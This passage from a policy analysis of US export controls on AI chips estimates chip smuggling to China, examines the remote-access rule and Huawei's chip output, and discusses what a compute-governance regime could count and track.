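Frequent changes also confuse the companies that must comply. In May 2026 the bureau had to confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the bureau's decision not to enforce the quotas had left this unclear. The November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

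### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up allegations from indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false claims and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by what each seems to sell, a method adapted from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

| Estimate through the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
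|---|---|---|
| From chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The combined median would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 percent of the world's.

Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling. If 200,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

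Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. In one, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment states that only $510 million worth reached China. In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, but the rest are not necessarily in China.

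The estimates in the table agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk built on the work of CNAS. CNAS (2025) called its data on Chinese online listings patchy and probably unreliable. Trade records are a better check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap suggests large-scale smuggling through Malaysia alone. The Montreal Protocol's licensing system made the same kind of comparison possible for CFCs.

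### Renting instead of importing

These figures exclude American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. For example, the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed sells Chinese customers time on chips in Southeast Asia. Nobody has a good count of how much China rents. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, but that covers the whole rental market, not just China's share.

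The November 2026 rule treats renting much like importing. Exporters need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 it is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,800, so the threshold is

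12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), exporters must also obtain the data centre's records on who owns its customers and should treat a refusal as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

A Chinese company could rent 700 chips at each of ten separate data centres and stay below the limit. But it would have trouble training one large model that way, because the rule counts linked sites together. Hidden ownership is probably a bigger weakness. The rule also covers customers outside China who train models for Chinese companies, but a data centre may not know what its customers do with their results.

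### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips deliver nearly seven times as much computing power on average, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

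About half of Huawei's chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would have been about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's. The gap is the product of two others:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per unit of HBM.

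For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or about 200. Epoch AI expects it to fall to 11 × 9, or about 100, by 2028. China would have made up most of its memory shortage by then, but Nvidia's lead in processors would have grown, partly because SMIC has no EUV machines. As the HBM chokepoint weakens, the older control on lithography becomes the more important one.

These forecasts could be wrong about memory. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, forecasts that China will become independent in memory by 2027 or 2028. But even assuming that Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold between 2026 and 2030, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

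### Do the controls slow China or help it?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls and says that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That roughly matches Epoch AI's figures for Chinese HBM alone, but not its figures for Huawei's total output. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips is better evidence. DeepSeek could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

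Critics of the export controls say that they give Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. Those customers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and its chips become easier to use. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says such predictions deserve to be taken seriously. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, went further and called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Huang had an interest in making that claim because Nvidia would gain from looser controls, and a former US official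 disputes it in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

US export controls probably both limit China's computing power and speed up its shift to domestic chips, but these effects arrive at different times. The controls have kept China short of computing power so far and, on Epoch AI's figures, will continue to until at least 2030. Whether they also speed up the shift to domestic chips depends on what China would have done without them. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. This suggests that its government wants a domestic industry whether or not it can buy from Nvidia, so looser controls would not necessarily keep China dependent.

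America's large lead in hardware has also produced only a modest lead in capability. Chinese models trail American ones by months, although China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The lag might have been even shorter without export controls.

### What could end the concentration

The most immediate change is in chip design, where Nvidia's biggest customers are becoming its competitors. Google's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Google relies on TSMC and the same three memory companies as Nvidia, so a governance regime that worked through TSMC would still cover Google's chips, but one that worked through Nvidia alone would lose coverage.

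Chinese lithography is the larger long-term threat. A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, argues that China could overtake the United States in computing power after 2030 if it masters EUV. Huawei also plans to get around its lack of EUV by stacking layers of circuits, but Epoch AI does not expect an AI chip made this way before 2030, two years after Nvidia's first such chip. The American uranium monopoly ended sooner than its owners expected, partly because people found ore wherever they looked, but EUV machines are much harder to obtain.

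Chips already installed become a smaller problem for governance each year, as long as the industry keeps growing. The computing power of new AI chips rises about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, chips more than a year old make up 1/2.5 = 40 percent of it, and those more than two years old make up 16 percent. A regime that fitted every new chip with a tracking device would cover 60 percent of computing power after one year and 84 percent after two. But if the regime also stopped production, the old chips would keep their share until they wore out.

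Better training methods weaken any fixed threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the rate used earlier, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 760 in about four and a half years. A company could then complete that run without reaching the limit in the November rule.

### What a regime could count

At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. At most 200 sites could have held 100,000 or more each, and the true number was lower because many chips were in smaller sites. Inspectors could visit 200 sites. But at the November rule's threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents, the same stock could fill some 26,000 sites, and inspectors would face the same problem as the officials who had to find China's foam workshops. The stock is also growing so fast that the maximum number of sites with 100,000 or more would rise from 200 to about 500 in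 a year.

Outsiders can already find the largest sites without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts to run them. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. At the Huawei site's 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a cluster of 760 would draw only 1.6 megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building.

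Tracking of individual chips has barely begun. TASS's *Nvidia commits to safeguards* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use its location system, which covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million processors in 2025 alone. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their processor imports and power use. These disclosures would help explain the gap in Malaysia's trade records.

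Published totals of AI computing power are still too rough to reveal cheating. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its count of the world's total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was larger than its median estimate of all the computing power that smugglers had taken to China. A treaty would need chipmakers and chip owners to submit declarations that inspectors could compare, much as they compare a nuclear plant's records with its stock of uranium.

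Even a perfect count would not show how the chips were being used. The same data centre can train a new model one week and run existing models for customers the next. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers, and that works only for chips outside China. Inspectors inside China would need permission from the Chinese government, which has seen the United States use its control over chips to hold China back. It might well refuse to let American companies track the chips it has left, and it would lose less by refusing as it made more of its own.
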